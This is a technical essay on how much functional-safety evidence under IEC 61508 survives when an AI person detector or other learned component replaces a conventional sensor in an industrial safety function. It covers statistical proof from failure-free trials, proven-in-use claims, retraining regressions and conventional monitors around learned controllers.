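The security evidence for the scanner mostly concerns who can change its boundary. The camera adds a model file, training images and perhaps a network connection for updates, and anyone who alters any of these can change what the detector recognises. Some attacks don't even require access to the system, such as the IET's example of a few stickers on a road sign that may lead a model to misclassify it. A printed pattern on a jacket might similarly cause a person detector to misclassify the wearer. The owner needs a way to confirm that the camera is running the approved version of the model, such as a checksum that the camera verifies each time it starts. The owner also needs an analysis of who could access the data and why they might want to.

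### The argument for keeping the rest

The supplier of the camera could accept all these losses and still object to starting again. The safety requirement has not changed, since the robot must still stop at SIL 2 when a person enters. The interface has not changed either, because the controller still receives an on/off signal, now from the camera instead of the scanner. The controller and contactors react only to that signal, however the sensor produces it. On this view, only the evidence about the sensor is in question. Owners already reason this way when they replace a scanner with a radar, and it would be odd to retest the two contactors because the new sensor works differently inside.

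This argument has good support. According to the IET, what the user needs from a safety system does not depend on the technology, so engineers can specify it in the conventional way. Pai's example shows how a requirement can be passed down to a learned component. The safety assessment of the aircraft system sets a limit of one lost warning in 1,000 flight hours, and a fault tree limits failures to track signs to four in 10,000 flights. Pai halves this to two in 10,000, because an average flight passes two signs, and uses the result to calculate how often the detector may miss a sign in a single image. The rest of the system stays where it was in the analysis. However, a failure is less serious in this example than in the robot cell, where nobody else stops the arm. The pilots are still looking for the signs themselves, and the safety assessment rates the loss of the warning as minor.

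The failure data, program reviews and test records for the contactors, the brakes and the controller's program remain valid, provided that the interface is checked and found to be the same. According to the manual for one of Pilz's own scanners, the scanner reaches PL d only if its two safety outputs are processed in two-channel mode. A controller designed for such a scanner is built to receive two separate signals that both switch off when something goes wrong, so a camera with a single output would invalidate the old evidence. How often the contactors switch also matters, because each operation wears them. The camera should cause fewer stops, so the old calculation should overestimate wear, but a detector that often misclassified shadows as people would wear the contactors out faster than the engineers had assumed.

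The boundary between the new component and the old ones can also be in the wrong place. In the earlier design that Pai adapted, the braking controller combined the results from successive images. Pai moves this step into the learned component because the step is too closely connected to that component to separate. If the owner of the robot cell put this step in the safety controller, the controller's program would change, and its verification would have to be repeated along with the detector's.

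Documents about unchanged parts may no longer support the same conclusions if they assume how the sensor fails. For example, tests on file show that the controller stops the robot if a wire breaks or the two signals disagree. These results are still correct, but when the detector misses a person, the wires are intact and both signals agree, so the tests no longer show that the controller will catch a dangerous sensor failure. IEC notes that the standards for particular types of sensor base their requirements on products with well-known technology. Replacing one such sensor with another is fairly safe because engineers know how both fail.

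The scanner was never perfect either, but that is a weak argument for inheriting its evidence, because a learned detector can fail in a different way. The annex on the probability of detection in IEC's scanner standard deals with errors in measured position, using a normal distribution as an example. Engineers can cover such errors by making the zone larger. A larger zone does not help if the detector fails to recognise a person in grey overalls, because that person can walk through the whole zone unnoticed.

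The hazard analysis has the same weakness. If the scanner also kept the arm from hitting carts, an engineer who compared only the written requirements would not notice that this protection was gone.

### When the owner changes how the cell is used

So far, the fence and the robot's speed have stayed the same, but that may change. The owner has paid for a camera that can tell people from carts and see the whole area, and may ask why the cell still needs a fence or why the robot has to run so slowly. The idea of removing the fence is older than AI. Keyence's *Safety Laser Scanners* already presents the company's devices as safeguards for robots without fences, and a sensor that seems to understand what it sees makes the idea more attractive.

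Suppose the owner takes the fence down. People can now approach from four sides instead of one, and they will cross the cell to save a few steps. Without the safety function, the hazardous event would then happen more often, which could move the cell from the middle column of the risk graph to the highest. If it does, the required level rises from SIL 2 to SIL 3, and the controller and contactors, whose evidence still held while the fence was up, need evidence for SIL 3 as well. The machine tool may also hide people from the camera on the side where the fence stood, and the fence may have been protecting people from other hazards, such as a casting that slips out of the gripper at speed.

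A higher robot speed has less obvious effects. If the arm moves 20% faster, the brakes have to absorb 44% more energy, because kinetic energy grows with the square of the speed. Although the brakes themselves haven't changed, the measured stopping time is no longer valid, and neither are the brake tests if they covered only the old speed. If stopping takes 100 ms longer, the boundary has to move outward by another 160 mm.

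Workers can change how a cell is used without any decision by the owner. DGUV reports large differences in how people behave around detection zones. Cautious people keep extra distance, while others optimise their routes and accept entering the zone occasionally, as long as little production is lost. These observations do not come from cells with trained detectors, so they cannot show how people would behave around such detectors. However, workers who see the robot keep moving as carts roll past might start to walk closer to it, and would then reach the arm sooner if the detector missed them.

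The impact analysis should therefore state which uses of the cell will lose their supporting evidence and which will stay the same. If the camera is part of a plan to remove the fence, the engineers should analyse both changes together. An owner who gets the camera approved first and removes the fence six months later will need a second impact analysis, because the first assumed that the fence was there.

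### Is the whole body of evidence reopened?

The change reopens all of the evidence in the sense that somebody has to review it, even where nobody has to produce it again. Every item in the table that still holds depends on a condition, such as two output signals, the same robot speed or the same number of people walking in, and only a review can establish that the condition is met. The review may be short. For the contactors, it could take an engineer an afternoon with the wiring diagram and the data sheets.

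In the second sense, the change reopens only part of the evidence. The owner can keep the failure data for the contactors, the verification of the controller's program, the brake tests, the measured stopping time and most of the hazard analysis. The owner still needs to test the complete chain once, from a person entering to the arm standing still, because nobody has yet run the old parts with the new sensor.

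However, the number of items is a poor measure of the work involved. The evidence that survives is mostly evidence that engineers know how to produce cheaply. The evidence the owner has to replace includes a specification that nobody can complete, tests without a standard test piece, and an account of failures that the equipment cannot report. The supplier is right that these mostly concern one component, but that component determines whether the robot stops.

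For each piece of evidence they keep, the engineers should write down the conditions it depends on, for example "brake tests valid up to the current arm speed and a casting weight of 40 kg". If a production manager later asks for a faster robot, they can see from the entry that the brake tests would no longer apply.

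## Can test results or years of service replace the lost evidence?

The camera's supplier cannot fill the gaps in the design evidence with better documents, because nobody can write a complete specification or interpret the trained parameters. The supplier can offer test results instead, by running the detector on a very large number of entries and counting the people it misses.

### The argument from better performance

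A hypothetical company has 1,000 robot cells like the invented one, each running 5,000 hours a year. With scanners, the stop function fails dangerously four times a year across all the cells, mostly when somebody leans in over the beam. Trained detectors would reduce that to one a year. Every year the company waits for an assessor to accept the detector, three more people end up within reach of a moving arm. On this view, an assessor who insists on a complete specification is allowing injuries that the detector would have prevented.

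IEC 61508 sets a failure target for a safety function, but Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) point out in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* that it never requires anyone to demonstrate the reliability of the software inside. They think such demonstrations should be routine, yet they know of very few projects that have carried one out and presented it adequately to assessors. A supplier with good reliability measurements for an AI component would therefore have evidence that most suppliers of conventional software lack.

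The claim that the detector "would fail once" is the weak point. Four failures and one failure in five million hours are both very low rates, and someone has to find out which is closer to the true rate before the company relies on the detector.

### How long a failure-free trial has to be

Let p be the probability that a function fails on one demand. If the demands are independent, the function passes n of them in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below a certain limit, engineers choose n so that a function exactly at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing every test:

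(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 20 ÷ −ln(1 − p). The logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3, and for small p the denominator is very close to p, so n is about 3/p. For 99% confidence, it is about 4.6/p. Similarly, a function that fails at a constant rate of λ per hour survives t hours with probability e^(−λt), so the trial has to last about 3/λ hours for 95% confidence.

Ladkin and Littlewood give the resulting test lengths:

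| Limit to demonstrate | Without failure, for 95% confidence | Without failure, for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| PFD below 0.1 | 30 demands | 46 demands |
| PFD below 0.01 | 300 demands | 460 demands |
| PFD below 0.001 | 3,000 demands | 4,600 demands |
| PFD below 0.0001 | 30,000 demands | 46,000 demands |
| PFH below 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 hours | 460,000 hours |
| PFH below 10⁻⁶ | 3 million hours | 4.6 million hours |
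| PFH below 10⁻⁷ | 30 million hours | 46 million hours |
| PFH below 10⁻⁸ | 300 million hours | 460 million hours |

The pressure tank needs a manageable number of tests. Its shutdown function needs a PFD of 0.002, and demonstrating that takes 1,500 demands without a failure. Real pressure rises occur once in ten years, but engineers can simulate one in minutes and finish all 1,500 within weeks.

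The robot cell needs a PFH below 10⁻⁶, which takes 3 million hours of operation to demonstrate, or about 340 years for one cell running day and night. The company with 1,000 cells would accumulate those hours in a little over seven months. It would need longer, however, because the electronics of the camera, controller and contactors already use up 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ of the limit. That leaves 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ for missed people, which takes 4.7 million hours to demonstrate.

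IEC's own table, in the 2010 edition of Part 7, is stricter. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* explains that the table uses the lowest failure rate in each SIL band, so SIL 2 requires 30 million hours. This may be because a component is only part of a safety function and should use only a tenth of the function's allowed failure rate. The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, accepts 70% confidence, which reduces the 30 million hours to 12 million.

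A good detector could also easily fail its trial by chance. One with a true failure rate of once in 5 million hours has only a 55% chance of running for 3 million hours without a failure. The trial can allow for one failure if the required time is increased by a little more than half. However, Analog Devices notes that some engineers accept no systematic failures and would correct the cause and start counting again. Correcting a detector usually means retraining it, and the retrained model starts with no operating record.

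The company can give its workers the camera's added protection while it collects these hours by mounting the camera beside the scanner and letting either device stop the robot. The scanner still covers everyone it covered before, and the camera also covers some of the people who lean in over the beam. The company continues to lose production whenever a cart crosses the boundary, but waiting to replace the scanner no longer leads to injuries that the camera would have prevented. Better performance is therefore a good reason to add the camera early, but a much weaker one for removing the scanner early.

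### What the formula takes for granted

A trial of 3 million hours proves very little unless certain conditions hold. According to Part 7, only people competent in statistics should use the techniques, but Ladkin and Littlewood report that many developers simply want to "put in the numbers" from their service records.

The demands have to be independent. At five entries an hour, 3 million hours contain 15 million entries. If they all came from one cell, they would mostly show the same twenty workers in the same overalls, and a frozen model tends to give the same answer to nearly identical images. A thousand cells provide more variety, though less than the number of entries suggests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) derives cautious limits on failure per demand without assuming independence. Statistical methods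 can therefore handle some dependence, but they cannot make up for situations that never occurred during the trial.

The demands also have to come from the same distribution as future use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two distributions be "not merely similar; but identical." They give the example of software that stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The supplier's service records leave out maintenance, so they contain no failures caused by this mode. If a new installation occasionally produces that combination by accident, the software will fail there, even though every other input matches the records. Similarly, a trial of the robot cell from April to October would contain hardly any winter coats, so it would not represent winter use.

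Somebody has to notice every failure. While the scanner and the camera run side by side, engineers can review the video whenever the scanner trips but the detector finds nobody. Most of those videos will show carts, so reviewing them is tedious, and a tired reviewer may overlook a person. If both devices miss someone, there is no event to review.

The system and its surroundings must stay the same, including in ways that nobody has thought of. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer assured the assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. Years of trouble-free service would not have revealed this dependence if nobody had jammed the signal.

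Finally, the software's response must depend only on its current input. A frozen detector meets this condition better than much conventional software. If it combines several images, engineers can treat the whole sequence, from a person's approach to the stop signal, as one input, provided that the software then returns to a known starting state. The condition is much harder to apply to an operating system. Ladkin and Littlewood discuss a client who wants to use an operating system at SIL 3 after 100 million failure-free hours. Everything that happens between switching the system on and switching it off counts as a single input, and that exact sequence will probably never recur, so the hours are weak evidence about the next installation.

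*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that Part 3 of IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, and highly recommends it for validating software at SIL 4, even though Part 7 states that extremely high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. A trial at SIL 4 could take 300 million hours.

### Proven in use

The standard has a formal route, which IEC calls Route 2S, for a supplier to argue that a component with a long record is "proven in use". Normally, a component gains its systematic capability through Route 1S, which means that its maker followed the standard during development. The requirements for Route 2S are in clause 7.4.10 of the second edition of Part 2.

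The main condition, which Omron reproduces from Part 2, is that the earlier conditions of use are the same as the new ones or sufficiently close to them. If they differ at all, the supplier has to show by analysis and testing that hidden systematic faults are unlikely enough for the required SIL. Analog Devices adds that an impact analysis must cover the differences, although the standard does not indicate which differences matter.

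The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) calls the requirements for a proven-in-use claim very demanding. The user needs a formal system for collecting failure data that separates safe from dangerous failures, recorded hours of operation, and evidence that the application is clearly comparable. The user also needs evidence of how the manufacturer controls quality and product versions, including a record of firmware revisions. A supplier may do the assessment, but the user remains responsible for it.

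The scanner's years of service cannot make the camera proven in use, because they are evidence only about the scanner. The camera may have its own service record. If 2,000 of these cameras have each counted people in warehouses for 5,000 hours a year over three years, they have run for 30 million hours in total, which matches even IEC's strict figure for SIL 2.

Much of this total does not count as evidence. Nobody recorded when the cameras missed people, since a wrong count hurt no one. Some of the cameras spent months in a storeroom. The supplier has also released five versions of the model, and the current version has run for only 1.5 million hours. Even if it had missed nobody in that time, the record would give only 78% confidence that its rate of dangerous misses is below one per million hours. The conditions also differ, because people in a warehouse mostly walk upright in bright vests,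 whereas workers in the robot cell bend down to pick up castings.

The guidance on such claims is about to change. In the second edition of IEC 61508 (IEC, 2010), Annex D of Part 7 is called "A probabilistic approach to determining software safety integrity for pre-developed software". Ladkin and Littlewood call its content sparse and sometimes misleading. In a 2022 mailing-list post, *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, Ladkin wrote that nearly everyone agreed the annex was not enough but many disagreed about what to add.

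IEC's 2025 voting draft of Part 7 renames Annex D "Statistical evaluation techniques for in service software elements", and IEC lists the annex's revision first among the changes. New headings cover when past operation is a useful guide to future use, examples of difficulties with statistical modelling, and Route 2S claims. The annex keeps tables of failure-free demands and hours. Voting has closed on Part 7, as it has on Parts 1 and 3. The annex remains informative, so it can help an assessor recognise a bad claim but adds no requirements.

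### What the scanner's record can lend to the detector

Another argument from the old record is that the stop function hardly ever failed with the scanner and the detector is better, so the function should be at least as reliable as before. Some regulators accept similar reasoning. French railway law requires that safety after a change be at least equivalent to what it was before, and the US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified route for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market.

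*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) works out how far knowledge of an old system can support a claim about a new one that does the same job in the same environment. The assessor has some knowledge of the old system's PFD and a confidence c, between 0 and 1, that the new system's PFD is no higher. The method finds the highest average PFD for the new system that is consistent with those beliefs.

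If the assessor knows that the old system's PFD is 0.001 and has confidence c that the new system is no worse, the worst-case PFD for the new system is 1 − (1 − 0.001)c. When c = 1, this is 0.001, the same as the old system's PFD, because certainty that the new system is no worse does not show that it is better. When c = 0.9, it is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1009, about a hundred times the old PFD, because the worst case assigns the remaining 10% of doubt to a new system that fails every time.

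Failure-free tests soon rule out such extreme cases. In the next example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old PFD is at most 0.001:

| Confidence that the new system is no worse | No tests | 10 tests | 1,000 tests | 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.111 | 0.00513 | 0.00104 | 0.001 |
| 99% | 0.021 | 0.00171 | 0.00101 | 0.001 |
| 100% | 0.011 | 0.00135 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Ten tests reduce the worst case from 11% to about 0.5%. The figure then levels off at 0.1%, however many more tests the new system passes, because a cautious assessor can always assume that the old system was exactly as good as the stated limit and that the new one is equal to it.

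To get below this floor, the assessor needs a stronger belief about the old system. If the assessor also believes there is a 50% chance that the old system has no faults, 10,000 tests lower the worst case to 0.000037, even with only 90% confidence that the new system is no worse. Someone might defend that belief about the tank's short shutdown program, but not about a stop function that is known to miss people who lean in over the beam.

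Littlewood and colleagues also warn against a shortcut that looks cautious but is too optimistic. An assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one might take the old system's probability distribution as the starting point for the new one and update it with the new test results. In one example, the old system's average PFD is about 0.001 and the new system passes 100,000 tests. The shortcut then gives an average PFD of about 0.000009, while the cautious limit is 0.000026, roughly three times as high. An assessor who uses it assumes that the replacement for a poor old system would be equally poor, so that tests would soon expose it. But the replacement might be just good enough to pass the tests and still fail fairly often.

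The old record does not always shorten the testing either. In another example, an assessor with 90% confidence needs 100,000 tests to claim a PFD of 0.000114, while the ordinary formula requires only about 40,000 at 99% confidence. With complete confidence, 100,000 tests support a claim of 0.000026, compared with 175,000 under the ordinary formula. The comparison is rough because the method that uses the old record limits an average, while the ordinary formula gives a confidence level. Littlewood and colleagues also chose the numbers only as illustrations.

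Littlewood and colleagues point out that a component can be more reliable by its own specification and still make the whole system less reliable, if the specification misdescribes the job. A detector that ignores carts could make the robot cell less reliable in this way if the scanner it replaces was accidentally preventing collisions with them. An owner who keeps the scanner and adds the camera as a second way to stop the robot can be far more confident that the change has not made the cell less safe, since the old protection is still there.

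The same mathematics applies when a system moves to a new environment. Ariane 5 reused the inertial platform of Ariane 4 on the mistaken assumption that the new rocket would be no more demanding. Moving a camera from warehouses to a robot cell relies on a similar assumption.

### Why a better average can hide new failures

Once the detector is in use, the supplier will want to replace it with improved versions. Version 2 may well miss fewer people than version 1, but it may also miss some people whom version 1 would have detected.

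Consider a test library with 10,000 recorded entries. Version 1 misses 100 of them and version 2 misses 60, so accuracy rises from 99.0% to 99.4%. Comparing the two versions entry by entry gives more detail:

| | Version 2 detects the person | Version 2 misses the person |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 detects the person | 9,875 | 25 |
| Version 1 misses the person | 65 | 35 |

Version 2 corrects 65 old errors and introduces 25 new ones, which machine-learning researchers call negative flips. The number of negative flips can't be calculated from the two accuracy figures alone. With the same totals of 100 and 60 errors, version 2 could have introduced anywhere from 0 to 60 new ones.

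Of the 25 people newly missed by version 2, 20 were crouching. The library contains 200 entries by crouching people, of which version 1 missed 6 and version 2 misses 24. Their miss rate has risen from 3% to 12%, while the rate for everyone else has fallen from about 1% to 0.4%. The average improved because only one entry in fifty involves crouching. A maintenance worker who crouches on every second entry is now about three times as likely to be missed as before, and is also less able to jump clear of the arm.

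Correcting ordinary software can also make it worse in places, but engineers can usually trace what a correction affects. Retraining can adjust millions of parameters together, so adding pictures of winter coats may change the model's output for a crouching worker in a T-shirt.

An entry-by-entry comparison takes little work once the library exists, and the supplier should report it along with the averages. It can find only errors for which the library has examples. The 3/p formula applies to each group separately, so even if version 2 had detected all 200 crouching people, the result would have shown only that it misses fewer than 1.5% of crouching people. If the specification lists 40 combinations of posture, clothing and lighting, and the owner wants to show a miss rate below one in a thousand for each, the library needs 120,000 independent entries.

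### From image accuracy to missed entries

Suppliers usually measure detectors on single images, but the safety function fails when the robot does not stop for an entry. Pai shows how to calculate the failure rate of a whole function from single-image results, using the aircraft warning system as the example. That system is allowed to miss a no-entry sign in at most two of 10,000 taxi operations. It confirms a sign if it finds it in at least six of its 12 images, so it fails when it misses the sign in seven or more.

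If each image is an independent trial with a miss probability of p, the probability of failure is

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result stays within the limit as long as p is no more than about 0.124. Pai rounds this down to a requirement of 0.1, for which the formula gives about five failures in 100,000 operations. A model that misses the sign in every tenth image could therefore be good enough for a function that may fail only twice in 10,000 operations. Low image accuracy alone does not rule out a learned component.

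But successive images are not independent, as Pai acknowledges. If low sun shines on the sign in one operation out of 1,000, and the model misses the sign in 80% of the images from that operation and 9% of the images from the others, the overall miss rate is still only 9.1%, which satisfies the requirement. Yet in nearly every operation with low sun, the model misses the sign in at least seven images, so the system fails about once in 1,000 operations, which is five times the limit.

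Pai therefore uses the formula only to set requirements. To verify that the component meets them, engineers have to test it on real sequences, where the images depend on each other. That makes the evidence harder to collect. Pai calculates that about 26,400 independent images are enough to keep the error in an estimated miss rate within 0.012, with a probability of 99.9%. Demonstrating the limit for whole operations with 95% confidence takes 15,000 taxi operations without a failure, even though a failure of this warning has only minor consequences. For the robot cell, with five entries an hour, the SIL 2 limit is one missed entry in five million, so demonstrating it again requires 15 million failure-free entries.

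The owner can make the task easier by relying less on the detector. Suppose workers also wear radio tags that stop the robot when a worker comes close, and that one entry in 100 is by somebody whose tag is missing or flat. If the tags and the detector fail independently, the detector can be allowed to miss one entry in 50,000, and the owner can demonstrate that rate with 150,000 failure-free entries. Six cells would record that many in a year. However, the owner needs to check that the failures are independent, because a visitor is more likely than a regular worker both to have no tag and to wear clothes unlike any in the detector's training data.

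## How is AI used in industrial safety systems today?

How much a new model puts in doubt depends on where engineers have placed it. In industry, a learned component can be in one of four places:

- outside the safety function, where it helps people to plan, analyse or maintain equipment
- in control of equipment that a conventional safety function guards
- beside the conventional protection, as a warning or a second way to stop the machine
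- inside the safety function, as the only part that can recognise the danger

The usage levels in TR 5469 are more detailed, but these four places are enough to sort the products on sale. Few products with a learned part have a public record of approval, and the table lists four. Two entries are based on documents from the examiners: FM Approvals' *Certificate of Compliance to IEC 61508* (2024) and an information sheet by IFA (2024), the testing institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers. The other two are based on weaker evidence, the makers' own announcements, which are Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) and a notice from LUIS.

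| Product | What the learned part does | What the approval covers | Level | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FL4000H flame detector | Distinguishes flames from other sources of infrared light | The detector, for low-demand safety functions, under Parts 1 to 3 of IEC 61508 | SIL 3 | April 2009, reissued May 2024 |
| NeuraSafe camera | Detects people near machines | The camera sensor, under EN 61508 | SIL 1 | Announced in 2025 |
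| Altendorf saw with Hand Guard | Detects hands near the blade | The complete saw, with the camera as an assistance system | PL c, according to the maker | On sale since May 2022 |
| LUIS EDGE AI camera | Detects people around construction machines | The camera, under two German test principles | None stated | March 2025 |

### AI outside the safety function

Myklebust and colleagues suggest several uses for AI in process plants that leave the shutdown function unchanged. A model could compare a new hazard analysis with earlier ones and flag conflicting assumptions. It could also sort reports of failures and demands, check whether a plant uses a device within the manufacturer's restrictions, or turn a safety specification into machine-readable data. These tasks are repetitive, and much of the time people spend on them goes to collecting information.

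The shutdown function runs without the model, so replacing the model does not change the equipment's tests, programs or certificates. A new model can still affect the figures that engineers use. Suppose a company tests each of its 100 shutdown valves once a year and has recorded four dangerous failures in ten years. The failure rate is 0.004 per valve per year, which gives a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.004 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.002. A new version of the model then wrongly classifies two of the four failures as harmless. The failure rate now appears to be 0.002, and the company calculates that it can test the valves every two years and keep the same PFD. The true PFD would be 0.004 × 2 ÷ 2 = 0.004, twice the company's figure.

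Replacing a model used this way therefore reopens any analysis that people accepted without checking the model's output. The IET suggests that if a person would have to pass a competency test to do the AI's work, the company could set similar criteria for the AI and test it at regular intervals. In the valve example, the company could test each new version on reports that engineers have already classified. Having an engineer read every report the model classifies as harmless would also catch the two mistakes, but it would use up much of the time saved.

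### A monitor that does not depend on the model

When a model controls the equipment itself, engineers can limit what it is able to do with a conventional monitor. This is a simple program with its own sensors, which they verify by the ordinary methods of IEC 61508. Take a robot arm that follows paths chosen by a learned controller and must never exceed 1 metre per second while people are near. A monitor for it could work like this:

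1. Two position sensors on each joint send their readings directly to a safety controller. The learned controller has no way to alter them.
2. The safety controller compares the two readings and treats a disagreement as a fault.
3. It calculates the speed of the arm and compares the result with a fixed limit.
4. If the speed is over the limit, or there is a fault, the safety controller switches off its output. The contactors open and the brakes grip.
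5. The arm stays still until somebody has found the cause and pressed a reset button.

The fixed limit has to be lower than the speed the arm must never exceed near people, because the arm can keep accelerating until the power goes off. If the monitor and contactors need 0.04 seconds to act, and the arm can accelerate at 5 metres per second squared, it can gain another 0.2 metres per second in that time. To keep the arm from exceeding 1 metre per second, the engineers should set the limit at 0.8 metres per second.

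None of the five steps depends on how the controller chose the path. If a badly trained model commanded 3 metres per second, the arm would still stop before it reached 1 metre per second. On this argument, developers could release a new model every week and the engineers could keep their evidence for the safety function, including the monitor's failure rates, the verification of its program and its stopping tests. The engineers would only have to show that each new model still cannot change the sensors, the limit or the output.

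The argument works well for speed, which a sensor on a joint measures directly. It fails if the monitor relies on the model's output to detect the danger, if stopping the equipment does not make it safe, or if the new model triggers the monitor much more often.

### A monitor that reads the model's output

In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) built a monitor for a trained pedestrian detector in a simulated car. The monitor checked the detector's output against a written rule rather than looking for pedestrians itself. The rule required anything the detector classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead to keep a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of the images.

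Yang and Wang ran 100 ordinary driving scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, low sun or partly hidden pedestrians. The monitor gave no false alarms in the ordinary scenarios. In 31 of the difficult ones, the detector failed without any sign of a fault, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one that it caught, glare hid a pedestrian for 12 successive images, and the monitor detected the failure because it had been tracking the pedestrian beforehand. Because there were only 31 failures, the monitor's true success rate could be anywhere between about 79% and 99%.

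The two missed cases matter more than the percentage. In both, the detector labelled a pedestrian as some other object, such as a statue, with high confidence. The rule applied only to objects labelled as pedestrians, so the monitor had nothing to check. Yang and Wang propose adding a rule that the detector must never label a pedestrian as a statue. That rule works in a simulator, which records what each object really is. On a road or a factory floor, only a separate sensor could supply that information.

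Changing the model also invalidates some of the evidence for a monitor of this kind. Yang and Wang adjust the thresholds until the monitor gives few false alarms and still catches the failures. If a retrained detector gave scores of 0.75 where the old one gave 0.85, the monitor would raise an alarm over pedestrians the detector had found. Lowering the threshold would stop these alarms, but somebody would have to repeat the 200 scenarios to learn how many failures the monitor would then miss.

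### When a worse model makes more demands

The IET warns that an AI system can increase the number of demands on a safety function. The learned valve controller on the pressure tank did this, which raised the required level from SIL 2 to SIL 3. If a new version of that controller caused two dangerous pressure rises a year, the shutdown function would need a PFD of 0.0001, the lowest value in the SIL 3 range.

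The demand rate would also have exceeded one per year, the threshold above which IEC 61508 uses the PFH instead of the PFD. A component certified only for low-demand use, such as the FL4000H, would then be outside the scope of its certificate, even though the component itself had not changed.

Each extra stop carries some risk. The IET mentions that a demand may leave a system in an abnormal state from which it has to recover. In a robot cell, for example, someone may have to climb in and free a half-gripped casting.

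Owners could install the new model and count the demands, but this would reveal a problem quickly only where demands are frequent. If a speed monitor normally trips ten times a month, forty trips in the first month would be an obvious warning. But a valve controller that causes a dangerous pressure rise every two years on average, instead of every ten, has a 61% chance of causing none in its first year, so the owner would probably see nothing unusual.

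The owner therefore needs an estimate before the change. Recorded plant data are a poor basis for one because they contain only situations that arose under the old controller. In a simulation, the process responds to the new controller's actions, including its mistakes, but someone then has to show that the simulation resembles the plant.

Installing a new model in this position therefore requires a new estimate of the demand rate and a reassessment of the required SIL. The existing evidence for the monitor can still be used as long as the required SIL does not rise.

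### A humanoid robot that falls when the power goes off

Most machines reach a safe state when their power is cut, but a walking humanoid robot falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, August 2026), a feasibility study by Siemens engineers, calls this the "fail-passive gap".

In one small work cell, measuring 3 metres by 1.5, a Unitree G1 EDU robot walks between two workstations carrying a one-inch cube. A conveyor closes off most of the cell. The open side has a light curtain, a row of light beams that a person interrupts by walking in. When someone interrupts the beams or presses the emergency stop, a safety controller sends a wireless message to the robot. Software on the robot's own computer receives the message and commands the balancing policy, the control program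 that keeps the robot upright, to bring the robot to a standing halt. If the messages stop arriving, a timer runs out and the robot also halts.

Most of this chain is conventional, and engineers can assess it by the usual methods. Ding and colleagues chose it because this lets them locate exactly where evidence is missing. They compare it with a Siemens reference design for ordinary machines, in which two contactors cut the power. The contactors have a PFH of 1.45 × 10⁻⁹, and the complete chain has a PFH of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹, which reaches PL e, the highest performance level. In the humanoid cell, the balancing policy takes the place of the contactors. Nobody has a failure rate for the policy, and the computer that receives the stop message has no safety rating, so Ding and colleagues claim no SIL or PL for the cell as a whole.

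Ding and colleagues have so far demonstrated only the stop that follows a loss of communication. They switched off the wireless access point, disconnected an antenna, disconnected the cable behind the access point and stopped the safety controller, three times each. In all 12 trials the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. That is encouraging for a prototype, but by the formula for failure-free tests, 12 successes show with 95% confidence only that the robot falls in fewer than about 22% of such stops. They leave measuring stopping distances and reliability to a later study.

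Stopping a biped is difficult because the robot can lose its balance if it halts too abruptly. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot has to put the foot down before it can stand still, so the stopping time depends on when in the stride the command arrives. Even when standing still, the robot needs working sensors, motors and software to stay upright, whereas a fixed machine with its brakes on needs none of them to stay in place.

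The stopping time also determines how far away the light curtain must be. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case total at about 1.1 seconds, in which a person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 1.76 metres. Their total appears to include a normal wireless delay of at most 39 milliseconds. With the full 192 milliseconds that the timer allows, their figures add up to about 1.27 seconds, in which the person covers about 2 metres. The gap closes faster if the robot is also walking towards the person.

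Ding and colleagues do not say whether the G1's balancing policy is learned, but the difficulty is the same for any software that must keep working after the stop. The free-change argument fails here because the stop command passes through the component that the developers want to replace. A new policy that took half a second longer to stop would add 0.8 metres to the distance. The engineers would also have to retest how often the robot falls, though they could keep the evidence for the light curtain and the safety controller. Until someone can quantify the policy's failures, Ding and colleagues recommend limiting the walking speed and treating a fall as a hazard that needs physical protection.

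### AI as a warning or a second way to stop

Several manufacturers sell AI person detection to assist drivers and leave the existing safeguards in place. *Person detection camera with integrated AI functionality* describes a forklift camera from Motec, a company that specialises in driver assistance. Controls, Drives & Automation's *AI people and object detection* (2025) reports on a similar product from SICK for vehicles and machines. The LUIS camera in the table uses deep-learning models and lets its owner set warning zones around a machine. The construction industry's accident insurer tested it under two test principles. One of these now has a newer edition, DGUV Test's *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (2026), which a retrained version submitted today would presumably have to meet.

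If the hazard analysis does not rely on the warning to reduce risk, very little of it has to be redone when the model changes, because the brakes, driver training and traffic rules were sufficient before the camera was installed. The owner should still find out whether drivers have come to rely on the camera. If the analysis does rely on the warning, a new model needs fresh evidence that it warns often enough. For example, if the analysis assumes a warning in nine encounters out of ten and the new model warns in only eight, the number of people who depend on the driver alone doubles.

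Hand Guard, a camera system on Altendorf's large table saws, acts by itself rather than only warning the operator. Operators of these saws work with their hands close to the blade. The standard safeguard is a cover above the blade, which people often fail to adjust correctly. Hand Guard uses software trained to recognise hands, which monitors the area around the blade. If a hand comes too close, the saw drops the blade below the table within a fraction of a second. Altendorf states that the examiners required PL c and correct operation at hand speeds of up to 2 metres per second.

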